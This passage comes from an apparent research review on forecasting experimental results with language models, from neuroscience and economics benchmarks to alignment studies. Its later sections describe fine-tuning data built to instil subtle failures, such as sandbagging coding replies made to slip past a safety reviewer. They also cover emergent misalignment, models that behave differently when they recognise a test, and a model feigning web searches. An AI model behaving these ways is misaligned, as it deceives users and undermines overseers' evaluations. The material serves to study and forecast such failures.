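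If the team wants to know how often the forecaster misses a dangerous intervention, n is the number of interventions that cause a failure. Suppose the team tests 200 interventions, ten of them cause a failure, and the forecaster warned about all ten. Then n is 10, and the forecaster could still be missing up to about one failure in four. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 60 failures without a miss. If only 5% of interventions cause a failure, the team would have to run about 1,200 of them.

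## Tests in neuroscience, social science and other fields

Few tests in machine learning are large enough to meet these requirements. Other sciences have published many more experiments, and researchers have used them to build four tests, each with hundreds of questions. The tests differ in what the forecaster sees and how it answers, which explains much of the difference in their results.

### Recognising the real result

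BrainBench, a neuroscience test, presents two versions of a research paper's abstract. One is the published version, and the other has the same background and methods but a different result, with "decreases" changed to "increases", for example. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took the abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* for 2023. Neuroscientists wrote 200 of the altered versions and GPT-4 wrote 100.

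The 15 language models in the main comparison didn't answer in words. Luo and colleagues calculated each model's perplexity on both versions and took the version with the lower perplexity as its choice. For a text of t tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp[−(1/t) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)]

A model that gives every token a probability of ½ has a perplexity of 2, and one that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1.

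On the 200 cases written by neuroscientists, the models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Random guessing would give 50%. For the fifth of answers with the highest self-rated expertise, the neuroscientists' accuracy was 66.2%. They were unpaid, judged about six of these cases each, and were not allowed to look anything up.

Luo and colleagues scored the experts' answers individually, although about five experts judged each case. If those five had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 74% of the time. Pooling the answers could have closed more than half of the gap, but not all of it.

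The main objection is that recognising a real abstract may be easier than forecasting a result. Researchers write the background section after they know their results, and they choose facts that lead up to them. Suppose an abstract opens by saying that one brain region inhibits another, then reports that stimulating the first region lowered activity in the second. The altered version reports a rise, which fits the opening less well. A model could use that mismatch to choose the real abstract, but a team planning the experiment would not have this clue because the abstract has not been written yet.

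Luo and colleagues checked whether the models used the whole abstract. Accuracy fell sharply when the models were given only the sentences with altered results, and also fell when the researchers mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so the models did draw on the background and methods. These checks can't show whether the models inferred the result from the methods or picked the version that the background was written to introduce.

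BrainBench is a dated hold-out at best, because some of the models may have trained on papers from 2023. To look for memorised abstracts, Luo and colleagues compared how well a standard compression program compressed each text with how well a language model predicted it. A text that compresses badly but has a low perplexity, meaning the model predicts it well, has probably been memorised. The abstracts showed no sign of this, but neither did scientific articles known to be in some models' training data, so the check is weak evidence of whether a model has seen a particular paper.

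A later experiment provides better evidence against leakage. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained small models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, so the training data ended before the test abstracts appeared. They trained some models on normal text and others on text with all its characters reversed. With both kinds of text, the smallest model (124 million parameters) roughly matched the experts, and the largest (774 million) beat them.

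This makes leakage an unlikely explanation for the high scores, but it strengthens the objection about recognition. Models this small can hardly reason about experimental design, so they must rely on patterns in what neuroscientists usually find or in how they write. Only patterns in the findings would help forecast a new experiment, and BrainBench can't distinguish them from patterns in the writing.

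The models and the experts found different cases difficult (the rank correlation was only 0.15), so it is useful to combine their judgements. Luo and colleagues report that combinations did better than either group alone. The follow-up study, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used the 100 cases written by GPT-4 because the models' lead over people was smaller on those cases. Experts would probably add less where the models are further ahead.

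### Simulating the participants

Social scientists can ask a language model to play the participants in an experiment instead of asking it for the result. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In such an experiment, one group might read a message about a policy while another reads nothing, and both then rate the policy. GPT-4 simulated each group's responses, and the difference between the two sets of responses was the forecast effect.

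In this working paper, GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with 476 measured effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. A revised version with Ashokkumar as first author appeared in *Nature* in 2026, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. In that version, GPT-4 matched the accuracy of pooled human forecasts, which is a harder standard than individual experts. The correlation stayed high for studies whose results were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't easily explain the overall result.

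The forecasts systematically overestimated the size of the effects, an error that a correlation doesn't reveal. One possible reason is that simulated participants process every word of a message that real participants skim. A team using this method would have to scale its forecasts down by a factor estimated from earlier experiments.

A high correlation across many experiments can also hide poor predictions within each one. Suppose three messages in one experiment change opinions by 1, 2 and 3 points, and three in another change them by 11, 12 and 13. A forecaster predicts 3, 2 and 1 for the first experiment and 13, 12 and 11 for the second. It ranked the messages in reverse order both times, but its forecasts have a correlation of 0.95 with the six results because it correctly predicted which experiment would have the larger effects.

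Megastudies, which test many interventions on the same outcome at once, avoid much of this problem. In a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A team choosing between four ways to reduce flattery is also comparing interventions on one outcome, so the lower correlations are more relevant to its decision.

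*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulated participants as unreliable, though sometimes close to real people in their behaviour. It mainly studies ways to use model predictions without replacing human participants. The unreliability is compatible with the high correlations, because a method can predict the general pattern across several hundred effects and still be badly wrong about the one a team needs.

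### Forecasting effects from registered plans

The economic trials that Vivalt used avoid BrainBench's main weakness because the forecaster reads only what the researchers registered. In one question, the forecaster estimates by how many percentage points eight pricing treatments, taken together, will change the share of shop visitors who buy something. Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the registered plans, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. Neither model had the finished papers.

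Most of the questions had no usable answer. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions on 39 papers and could match 5,307 to a reported result. After converting the results to standard deviations and removing poor matches, Vivalt had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The people and models checking the matches had no access to the forecasts, so the forecasts couldn't influence which matches they kept. But the test covers only about a tenth of the original questions, and researchers may be less likely to report an outcome that didn't change.

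GPT-6 Astra answered the 862 questions from the 21 papers published since May 2026:

| Absolute error, in standard deviations | GPT-6 Astra | Mean effect in the other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.053 | 0.082 |
| Mean | 0.098 | 0.122 |

If exam scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is 0.8 points. That is small, but so are most effects in these trials. The model's median error was 35% lower than the rule's and its mean error was 20% lower, so it was useful but not dramatically better than a single average.

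The comparison with groups of similar older studies also needs a correction, because the older studies had larger effects. When Vivalt rescaled those effects to match the new studies, the benchmark's mean squared error fell from 0.095 to 0.035, compared with 0.021 for GPT-6 Astra. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). On the 32 papers published since February, four of the five models tested did significantly better than the rescaled benchmark.

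The test's 862 questions come from only 21 papers, which is a small sample. Three of those papers had plans that described pilot results, and they account for 611 of the questions. When every paper is weighted equally, excluding these three raises the model's mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.023 and the rule's from 0.035 to 0.038, so pilot results don't explain the model's lead.

#### How well the leakage screens worked

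Vivalt searched seminar abstracts, slides, authors' web pages and news reports for early disclosures, and excluded any paper with even one possible disclosure. Vivalt dropped one paper because an author had described a similar finding to the press, without saying which experiment it came from. When asked, the models recognised some results from excluded papers, so asking them did detect some leaks.

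GPT-6 Astra's stated cut-off is 30 April and its test begins in May, which leaves no safety margin. The training data of Claude Opus 4.6 ended in August 2025, about nine months before the first of these papers, yet its mean squared error on them was 0.0226, close to GPT-6 Astra's 0.0213. If leaked results had produced GPT-6 Astra's score, the older model should have done much worse. Even GPT-5.1, with a cut-off in September 2024, had an error of 0.0299, lower than the rule's 0.0348.

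The models also still beat the rule after Vivalt removed up to half of their papers, starting with the best-predicted ones.

The test includes no human forecasters and covers only trials with detailed plans. Models tended to forecast more accurately when a study's plan was longer, so they would probably make larger errors on a brief proposal.

### Questions that require an answer of one's own

*SciPredict*'s questions are among the hardest in these tests. Its 405 questions cover 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology and come from papers published after 31 March 2025. Each describes an experiment's set-up and what the researchers measured. About 40% of the questions are multiple-choice, 32% ask for a written prediction, and 28% ask for a number, which has to fall within a range set by an expert.

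On *SciPredict*, fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and the experts scored about 20%. These scores can't be compared with BrainBench's 81.4%, because guessing gets half of the BrainBench questions right but almost none of *SciPredict*'s written or numerical ones. If each multiple-choice question in *SciPredict* had one correct answer among three or four options, guessing on those alone would get 10% to 13% of all its questions right.

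Accuracy fell for nearly all the models when the researchers removed the options from the multiple-choice questions and asked for a written prediction. The experiments were the same, so part of the original score came from having the correct answer listed among the options.

The experts' scores by field are consistent with 82 correct answers out of 405, which has a 95% interval of 17% to 24%. The best model's 26% is therefore only weak evidence that it beats experts, especially since it was the best of fifteen models. About three quarters of the experts had doctorates. The researchers say they matched each expert to questions in an area of active research, but their list of the experts' fields includes zoology for questions on optics and quantum physics, so true specialists might have scored higher.

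The cut-off date is also a weaker safeguard against leakage than the paper suggests. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out in late 2025, so their training data may include some of the papers from that spring. However, the scores are so low that leakage can't have helped much.

Background information written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points on average. Restating facts in the prompt helped even when the model had already learned them. Most models did worse when they first wrote their own background information than when they had none, probably because they added irrelevant or incorrect claims.

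#### Knowing which outcomes are predictable

The experts' ratings of each outcome's predictability were a good guide to their accuracy, unlike the models' ratings. The experts were right on about 80% of the outcomes they rated most predictable, 5% of those they rated least predictable, and about 20% overall. If their accuracy was at least 5% at every rating, they gave the highest rating to at most about a fifth of the questions.

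The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. But they did better on questions that the experts rated as predictable.

### Why confidence is informative in some tests and not in others

Luo and colleagues call their models calibrated, Vivalt reports fairly good calibration, and *SciPredict* reports severe failures of it. The three studies checked different things:

| Study | How the models expressed confidence | What the researchers checked | Result |
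|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Difference in perplexity between the two versions | Does accuracy rise with the size of the difference? | Yes, for all 15 models |
| Vivalt | Stated 10th and 90th percentiles | Do 80% of results fall between them? | 75% to 83% for five models, 65% for GPT-5.1 |
| *SciPredict* | Stated ratings from 1 to 5 | Does accuracy rise with the rating? | Not consistently |

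The BrainBench models never stated probabilities that could be compared with observed frequencies. Luo and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into 20 groups and checked whether accuracy rose with confidence. This tests whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model could pass even if its accuracy rose only from 78% to 84% across the groups, although its confidence would then be of little practical use.

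Vivalt's test concerns stated probabilities, but a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything about the individual trials. If 80% of past effects lay between −0.05 and 0.25 standard deviations, giving that interval every time would also achieve about 80% coverage. The models' errors were larger where their intervals were wider, which is better evidence because it shows that the widths contained some information about which effects were hard to predict.

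The *interval score* rewards both qualities. For an 80% interval from l to u, the score is the width u − l plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside the interval. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an interval from 0 to 0.20 and the result is 0.25, the score is 0.20 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.70. An interval from 0 to 0.30 would have scored 0.30. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters gain nothing by making every interval very wide.

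Luo and colleagues measured confidence from the model's internal probabilities, and they suspect that asking a model in words gives less reliable judgements. *SciPredict* asked models to state their confidence in words because many commercial models don't reveal their internal probabilities, and probabilities for single tokens don't translate directly into confidence in a whole claim. This difference probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Vivalt also asked in words and got useful intervals.

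The form of the question affects how easily a model can judge its confidence. When a question has only two possible answers, a model can compare them directly, and the size of the difference is a natural measure of confidence. In economics, most effects are small, so a model that has read many trials can judge roughly how far a new trial's effect might be from the usual size. A model writing a prediction in chemistry has neither aid. It has to produce one claim out of many possible ones and then rate its own prediction on a five-point scale with no fixed meaning.

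Newer models may be better at judging their own uncertainty. GPT-5.1 had the worst coverage of the six models Vivalt tested, and the *SciPredict* models are about as old as GPT-5.1 or older. But the BrainBench models are older still, and their confidence was informative, although the researchers measured it differently.

The experts' ratings in *SciPredict* tracked both the experts' accuracy and the models', so the outcomes can't all have been equally unpredictable.

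No study changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed, so nobody knows how much each contributes. A tester could find out by giving the same models the same questions and measuring confidence in several ways, such as stated probabilities, intervals, and agreement between repeated answers.

### What carries over to machine learning experiments

Accuracy figures from these fields don't carry over to machine learning. Economists have run many trials of cash transfers, tutoring and reminders on people, who respond in much the same way from one decade to the next. A fine-tuning method may have only a few similar earlier experiments to compare it with, all on models that developers have since replaced. Machine learning has the advantage that testers can often rerun an experiment to measure how much its result varies, which economists can seldom do.

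Machine learning researchers rarely register plans, so a tester who wants descriptions written before the experiment may have to use proposals, public issue trackers such as Marin's, or internal planning documents. The tester should also report how many planned experiments never produced a usable result, as Vivalt did.

Past results from the same set-up seem more useful than general background. Expert notes added about three points in *SciPredict*, whereas records from the same environment greatly improved Opus 5's rankings in the study by Wang and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but it suggests that a team should first collect its own earlier runs, and write a literature summary only if it has time left.

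An experienced researcher could, with little effort, rate how predictable each experiment is before anyone sees the forecasts. The tester could then check whether the model is more accurate on the experiments rated as predictable, and whether the researcher's ratings predict its accuracy better than the model's own ratings do. The researcher's ratings may not be better, since Wen and colleagues' experts did no better than chance at predicting machine learning results.

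A team could also simulate its fine-tuned models, as the social science studies simulate participants. It would ask a language model to answer the flattery prompts as a model fine-tuned with each method would, then compare the rates of flattering answers. The social science results suggest that these forecasts would exaggerate the effects and rank the methods less reliably than a correlation pooled over many different experiments implies. The team could measure both problems on methods it has already tried.

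## Testing forecasts about alignment interventions

In most of the tests so far, the outcome was a score that researchers were trying to raise. Forecasts about alignment concern how a model will behave, and one well-known result suggests that people find this hard to predict. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after they fine-tuned it only on insecure code. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about follow-up experiments, Betley and colleagues surveyed experts before publishing, and the responses showed the result was highly unexpected.

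Surveying experts before publication was sensible, because people who know a result tend to overestimate how well they would have predicted it. But the researchers already had the result, and it was worth publishing partly because it was strange. Suppose a field runs 100 fine-tuning experiments, and experts correctly give each a 2% chance of a bizarre outcome. About two will have bizarre outcomes, and experts surveyed about those two will be surprised even though their probabilities were right.

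The survey therefore suggests that experts would not have warned a developer about this result, but it can't show how well they forecast in general. Measuring that would take many questions, chosen before anyone knows the answers, including some about experiments in which nothing strange happens. Current language models were probably also trained on text about emergent misalignment, so if they forecast new cases well, that doesn't show they would have foreseen the first one.

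### Forecasting harm from training data

Chen and colleagues built AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 questions. Each question combines one of 17 models, one of 32 fine-tuning datasets and one of 16 failure modes.

| Kind of dataset | Number | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately flawed | 10 | Replies that show one failure mode in one field, such as false confidence about finance |
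| Benign | 6 | Checked questions and answers, on law or astronomy for example |
| Real training data | 16 | Samples of two public collections, Dolci and UltraChat, with up to 50% flawed replies mixed in |

GPT-4o drafted each flawed reply, GPT-5 confirmed that it showed the failure mode, and a GPT-5 monitor confirmed that the flaw was too subtle for a safety reviewer to flag. In the coding dataset, for instance, the failure mode is sandbagging. The assistant calls a task "a bit complex" and gives a deliberately shallow solution.

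As noted earlier, a "yes" requires a significant rise in misaligned answers that also exceeds the drift from benign fine-tuning. The significance check compares the 200 questions before and after fine-tuning with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the changes lean upwards, and requires p < 0.05. A rise of half a percentage point can pass it. The minimum rise for each model and failure mode is:

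threshold = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change after fine-tuning on the six benign datasets. Chen and colleagues chose K for each model so that at most 5% of benign results left out of the calculation would cross the threshold. Suppose benign data raises a model's rate of flattering answers by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and K is 3. The threshold is then 0.5 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.7 points, so a dataset that raises the rate by 4 points counts as harmful.

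Some models hardly change after benign fine-tuning, so their thresholds are close to zero. Among the "yes" cases outside the benign datasets, 15% were rises of less than one percentage point. Requiring a minimum rise of one or two points left the main forecaster's AUROC between 0.79 and 0.83, so the results don't depend on these small rises. Chen and colleagues also estimated that 2.2% of the labels would change if they sampled the answers again. Repeating the fine-tuning would probably change more labels, because the estimate leaves out variation between training runs.

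The benchmark's labels record only whether a dataset increases bad behaviour, so "No" covers both datasets that change nothing and datasets that improve the model. The team with the flattering model wants to know which method will reduce flattery, but even a forecaster with a perfect score could tell the team only which methods would make it worse.

Chen and colleagues held out the five models with the highest scores on a general capability index, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and trained their forecaster on results from the twelve weaker models. They also held out nine datasets. Each of the 426 test questions pairs a held-out model with a held-out dataset, so the test imitates forecasting a stronger model's results from those of weaker ones. The training models score 9 to 23 on the index and the test models score about 24 to 37, a moderate difference.

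### From four signals to a probability

The best forecaster in the study is a language model combined with a formula. It works as follows.

1. It looks up how often the failure mode appeared in the training results (α).
2. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 rows and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report and scores how coherently the data pushes a model towards the failure mode. The average of five readings is the second signal (γ).
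3. The highest of the dataset's coherence scores across all failure modes is the third signal (B). It matters because data with one strong flaw often causes several kinds of bad behaviour.
4. The fourth signal is how often the target model already picks the misaligned answer before fine-tuning (b).
5. The formula standardises each signal, using the training set's mean and standard deviation, and adds them up with fixed weights:

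z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

6. It turns the sum into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Chen and colleagues chose the weights in this *logistic regression* that best fit the training results. If all four signals are average, z is −1.97 and the probability is 12%. If B and γ are both one standard deviation above average, z rises to −0.07 and the probability to 48%. If the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average, the probability rises to 71%.

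The regression cannot separate the effects of γ and B, because B is the highest of the γ scores and the two have a correlation of 0.97. The negative weight on γ is therefore not evidence that data pushing towards sycophancy makes sycophancy less likely. Leaving γ out raises the AUROC only slightly, from 0.797 to 0.802.

Chen and colleagues also tried more flexible formulas. On new datasets with familiar models, some of these did better than the logistic regression, with AUROCs of up to 0.95 against 0.92. On the stronger test models, those same formulas scored 0.74 to 0.77, while the regression scored 0.79. Choosing a formula by testing only on familiar models would therefore have led to a worse choice. The researchers avoided this by leaving out one training model at a time and choosing the formula that best predicted the one left out.

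### Does the forecaster beat simple rules?

When Chen and colleagues prompted 17 frontier language models directly, the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, so some were no better than guessing. When the target models forecast their own behaviour, the AUROC was 0.448. The target models are weaker than the other forecasters and might be bad at any forecasting task, so this result may not reflect poor self-knowledge.

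The table compares other forecasters with the rule of always forecasting the test set's base rate of 22.3% (95 of 426 cases). The rule's Brier score and the skill column were calculated separately, using the published figures.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 | 0.23 |
| Regression on α and b, without reading the dataset | 0.736 | 0.148 | 0.15 |
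| Failure mode's own base rate (α) | 0.713 | 0.153 | 0.12 |
| Inkling, an open model, fine-tuned on the outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 | 0.05 |
| Always 22.3% | 0.5 | 0.173 | 0 |
| Inkling, prompted | 0.553 | 0.190 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted with all four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 | −0.19 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the regression did with the same signals, but its probabilities were so far off that its Brier score was worse than the constant forecast's. Its ranking could still help a team decide which datasets to inspect first.

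The regression's skill of 0.23 partly reflects how common each failure mode is. Its skill is only 1 − 0.134/0.153 = 0.12 relative to the failure mode's base rate, and about 0.09 relative to the regression that takes no input from the dataset.

Those comparisons understate how much reading the data helps a team choose between datasets. A failure mode's base rate is the same for every dataset, so it can't help with that choice. When Chen and colleagues calculated the AUROC within each failure mode, the base rate scored exactly 0.5. The regression on α and b scored 0.70, and adding the dataset signals raised this to about 0.80.

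Within a single dataset, reading the data made no difference to the AUROC, which was 0.84 either way. Three of the four signals don't depend on the target model. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the forecaster as mainly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model. The forecaster would be little help to a team that had already chosen a dataset and wanted to know which of its models could safely train on it.

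Another serious alternative is to try the data on a weaker model first. When the prompted forecasters saw the same dataset's effects on weaker models, their AUROCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, with most of the gain coming from the first weaker model. These scores are still below 0.801, but the forecasters read the results from a table in their prompt and had not been trained to weigh them. A regression fitted to the same results might do better.

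### How much the test covers

Six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat, with different shares of sycophantic replies or none. The other three cover sandbagging in coding, sycophantic business advice, and benign health questions. The reported range for the AUROC, 0.774 to 0.827, is one standard error on either side of the estimate. It was calculated as if all 426 questions were independent, so it does not account for the similarity among the UltraChat datasets. When Chen and colleagues redrew the split between training and test data 200 times, the AUROC varied from 0.71 to 0.90. That range is a better guide to how the forecaster might do on other models and datasets.

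Some of the contrasts are also stark. Every row in two of the datasets is deliberately flawed, while the health dataset is benign. The health dataset also helped set the thresholds for its own labels. Removing it from the threshold calculation changed eight labels and hardly affected the AUROC, but nearly all of its answers were still "no". A forecaster could get many questions right by recognising which datasets were built to be harmful. A tester could measure how much the regression adds beyond this by scoring a rule that gives one probability to the deliberately flawed datasets and another to the rest.

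Chen and colleagues list no human experts among their forecasters, so their results can't show whether the regression forecasts better than people who work on fine-tuning. The survey about emergent misalignment can't provide that comparison, because it concerned a different question and only one finding.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that rates of emergent misalignment measured in open-ended tests depend on the judge and the scoring threshold, and that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. Chen and colleagues use multiple-choice answers, which need no judge, and measure each failure mode separately.

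The same paper warns that misalignment can be hard to tell from a general loss of ability after fine-tuning. Multiple-choice questions don't remove that problem, because a model too damaged to understand them would pick the misaligned answer about 25% of the time by chance, compared with about 3% for the models before fine-tuning. The threshold from benign data allows for ordinary damage, but if flawed data damages a model more than benign data does, some "yes" labels may reflect confusion instead of misalignment.

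All the fine-tuning in the benchmark used 1,000 prompts with model answers. Developers also train models on far more data and by reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues did not test forecasts for either.

### Removing the data behind a predicted failure

A developer who trusts a forecast of harm could try to remove the cause of that harm. Chen and colleagues tested this by forecasting the effect of a dataset, then giving a classifier the forecast and each row, and dropping the rows it identified as showing the predicted behaviour. They repeated these steps until no forecast was above its benign level.

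They first tried the classifier on a mixture of benign rows, sycophantic business advice and sandbagging in coding. Without the forecast, it found 2% of the sandbagging rows. Rewording its prompt raised this to 9%, and adding the forecast raised it to 21%.

The method removed 244 of 1,000 ordinary UltraChat rows. The researchers compared this with keeping every row and with deleting 244 rows at random. The table shows how much fine-tuning on each dataset raised the rate of misaligned answers, in percentage points averaged over 15 failure modes, with any decrease counted as zero.

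| Model | All rows | Forecast-based removal | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Forecast-based removal beat random removal on the two open models but did worse on GPT-4.1. Compared with keeping all the rows, it produced a reduction of more than half a point only for Qwen3.5-4B. Chen and colleagues consider a change of roughly half a point too small to matter. There was little misalignment to remove in this data. When they mixed in 10% sycophantic rows, filtering cut the resulting rise by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron-3 Super.

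They then tested the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which one model holds a conversation with another and a judge scores how concerning the second model's behaviour is, from 1 to 10. Across 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns, the average score was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on all the rows, and 2.91 after forecast-based removal. The 0.04 difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from zero. In conversations of up to 10 turns, the filtered version did slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

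This is weak evidence against filtering, since fine-tuning on the unfiltered data barely changed the Petri score. But it does mean nobody has shown that the forecasts predict behaviour in conversation. A better test would use datasets that clearly change the score and compare the forecasts directly with those changes.

### Forecasts from a model's internals

Models can pick up a preference from training data that has no visible connection to it, which researchers call *subliminal learning*. Reading a dataset may therefore not be enough to predict its effects. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects from the numbers inside the model, without training it.

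Their method runs each training example through the original model and records the *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer, for the example's last token. It averages these over the dataset, multiplies the average by a chosen number, and adds the result to the original model's hidden states while that model answers a test question, such as what its favourite animal is. The share of answers that name the panda is the forecast for the fine-tuned model.

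They tested this on datasets that people and language models had screened for any visible link to the target. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the target.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

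The forecasts were close for the panda and the UK. The Reagan forecast got the direction right but missed most of the effect, and the New York forecast got the direction wrong. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also cut the New York answers, to 0.8%, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning itself rather than from anything hidden in the dataset. A control with benign data, like the one Chen and colleagues used, would separate the two effects.

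The mean error over the four targets is 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46.0 for a rule that predicts no change. Wang, Xu and colleagues also forecast the rate of unsafe answers after training on four other datasets. Their mean error there was 4.0 points, and predicting no change would have given 4.2. (Both comparisons are a separate calculation from their published results.)

Even this small advantage is doubtful because they tried multipliers between 0 and 8 and reported the best result as the prediction. A developer making a real forecast would have no result to compare with, so they would have to fix the multiplier in advance. The choice matters a great deal. In one of the tests on Reagan, a multiplier of 2 gave forecasts of about 20%, while a multiplier of 3 often made the model produce nonsense.

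Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (*Anatomy of Post-Training*, 2026) predicted the effects of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's hidden states into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as refusing a request or using bold text. They predicted that training would make a feature more common if it was more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones.

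They then compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after training on Dolci's preference data. Across groups of related features, the predicted and actual changes had an R² of 0.9. R² fell to 0.58 when they predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt. They attribute this partly to the rarity of some kinds, which often make up only about 0.1% of the data.

These results are impressive, but the task was easier than forecasting a new failure mode because the researchers measured the changes with the same features they used for the predictions, on prompts from the model's training dataset. The evidence also comes from one model and one dataset. The most useful check for alignment was a separate safety test. The method showed that some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, which suggested that training would weaken the model's safeguards, and the trained model did score worse on the test.

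Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to the test questions alone, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Such a forecast could identify the questions a model is most likely to give misaligned answers to. It can't help a team choose between datasets, because it uses nothing from the training data.

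Methods that use a model's internals require access to its weights, so they suit developers better than outside testers. Chen and colleagues could not run them on the proprietary models in their test set.

### Forecasting a finished model's behaviour

Once a model exists, a developer can run it to forecast how it will behave in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took real, de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each was the forecast for the released model. After release, the same grader measured the rates in real conversations.

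The researchers compared these forecasts with two alternatives. One assumed that the previous model's rate would not change. The other used results from OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. The researchers adjusted these results using the relationship between past test results and past rates in use, which they could do for nine of the 20 kinds.

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the Open Science Framework, a public registry, on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By their account, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the alternatives, and the corrections made the simulation look worse. The table shows whether the simulation had the better average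 logarithmic score at each stage, with one-sided p-values.

| Forecasts | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Worse (p = 0.64) | Better (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | Better (p = 0.20) | Better (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | Worse (p = 0.66) | Better (p = 0.047) |

Only the forecasts in the first row were sealed before release, and in that row the simulation did not significantly beat either alternative. After the corrections, there is modest evidence that it beats the difficult prompts but no evidence that it beats predicting no change. Williams and colleagues say the corrected comparison should not count as confirmation.

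They also point out that the simulation's predictions were closer than the no-change rule's for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. But a rule that predicts no change will do badly on cases chosen because the rate changed. Grouping the cases by predicted change would be a fairer check.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently more common than others. In real use of GPT-5.4, for example, the grader found harassment in 63 of every 100,000 replies and extremism in about 5. The previous model's rates were 56 and about 1, so a forecast that simply reused them would also have correctly ranked harassment as more common.

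The simulation predicted the direction of change better than the difficult prompts did. In the 27 cases where Williams and colleagues could compare the two, the simulation was right 20 times and the prompts 16 times. For the 13 larger changes, the simulation was right 12 times and the prompts 7 times. Three of the prompts' six errors on these larger changes were ties, because no model had failed any of the extremism prompts.

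The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that if the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

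Simulation has an advantage over ordinary safety tests because models often recognise ordinary tests and may behave differently during them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate close to that of real ones. A forecaster trained on ordinary test results, such as the one Chen and colleagues built, may therefore learn to predict how models behave when they recognise a test.

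Outsiders can also use the method, though less accurately. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Neither version is much use for forecasting very rare events, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

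All of these forecasts require a finished model, so they can help a developer decide whether to release it, but not which of several training methods to pay for.

### A sealed test of methods that reduce flattery

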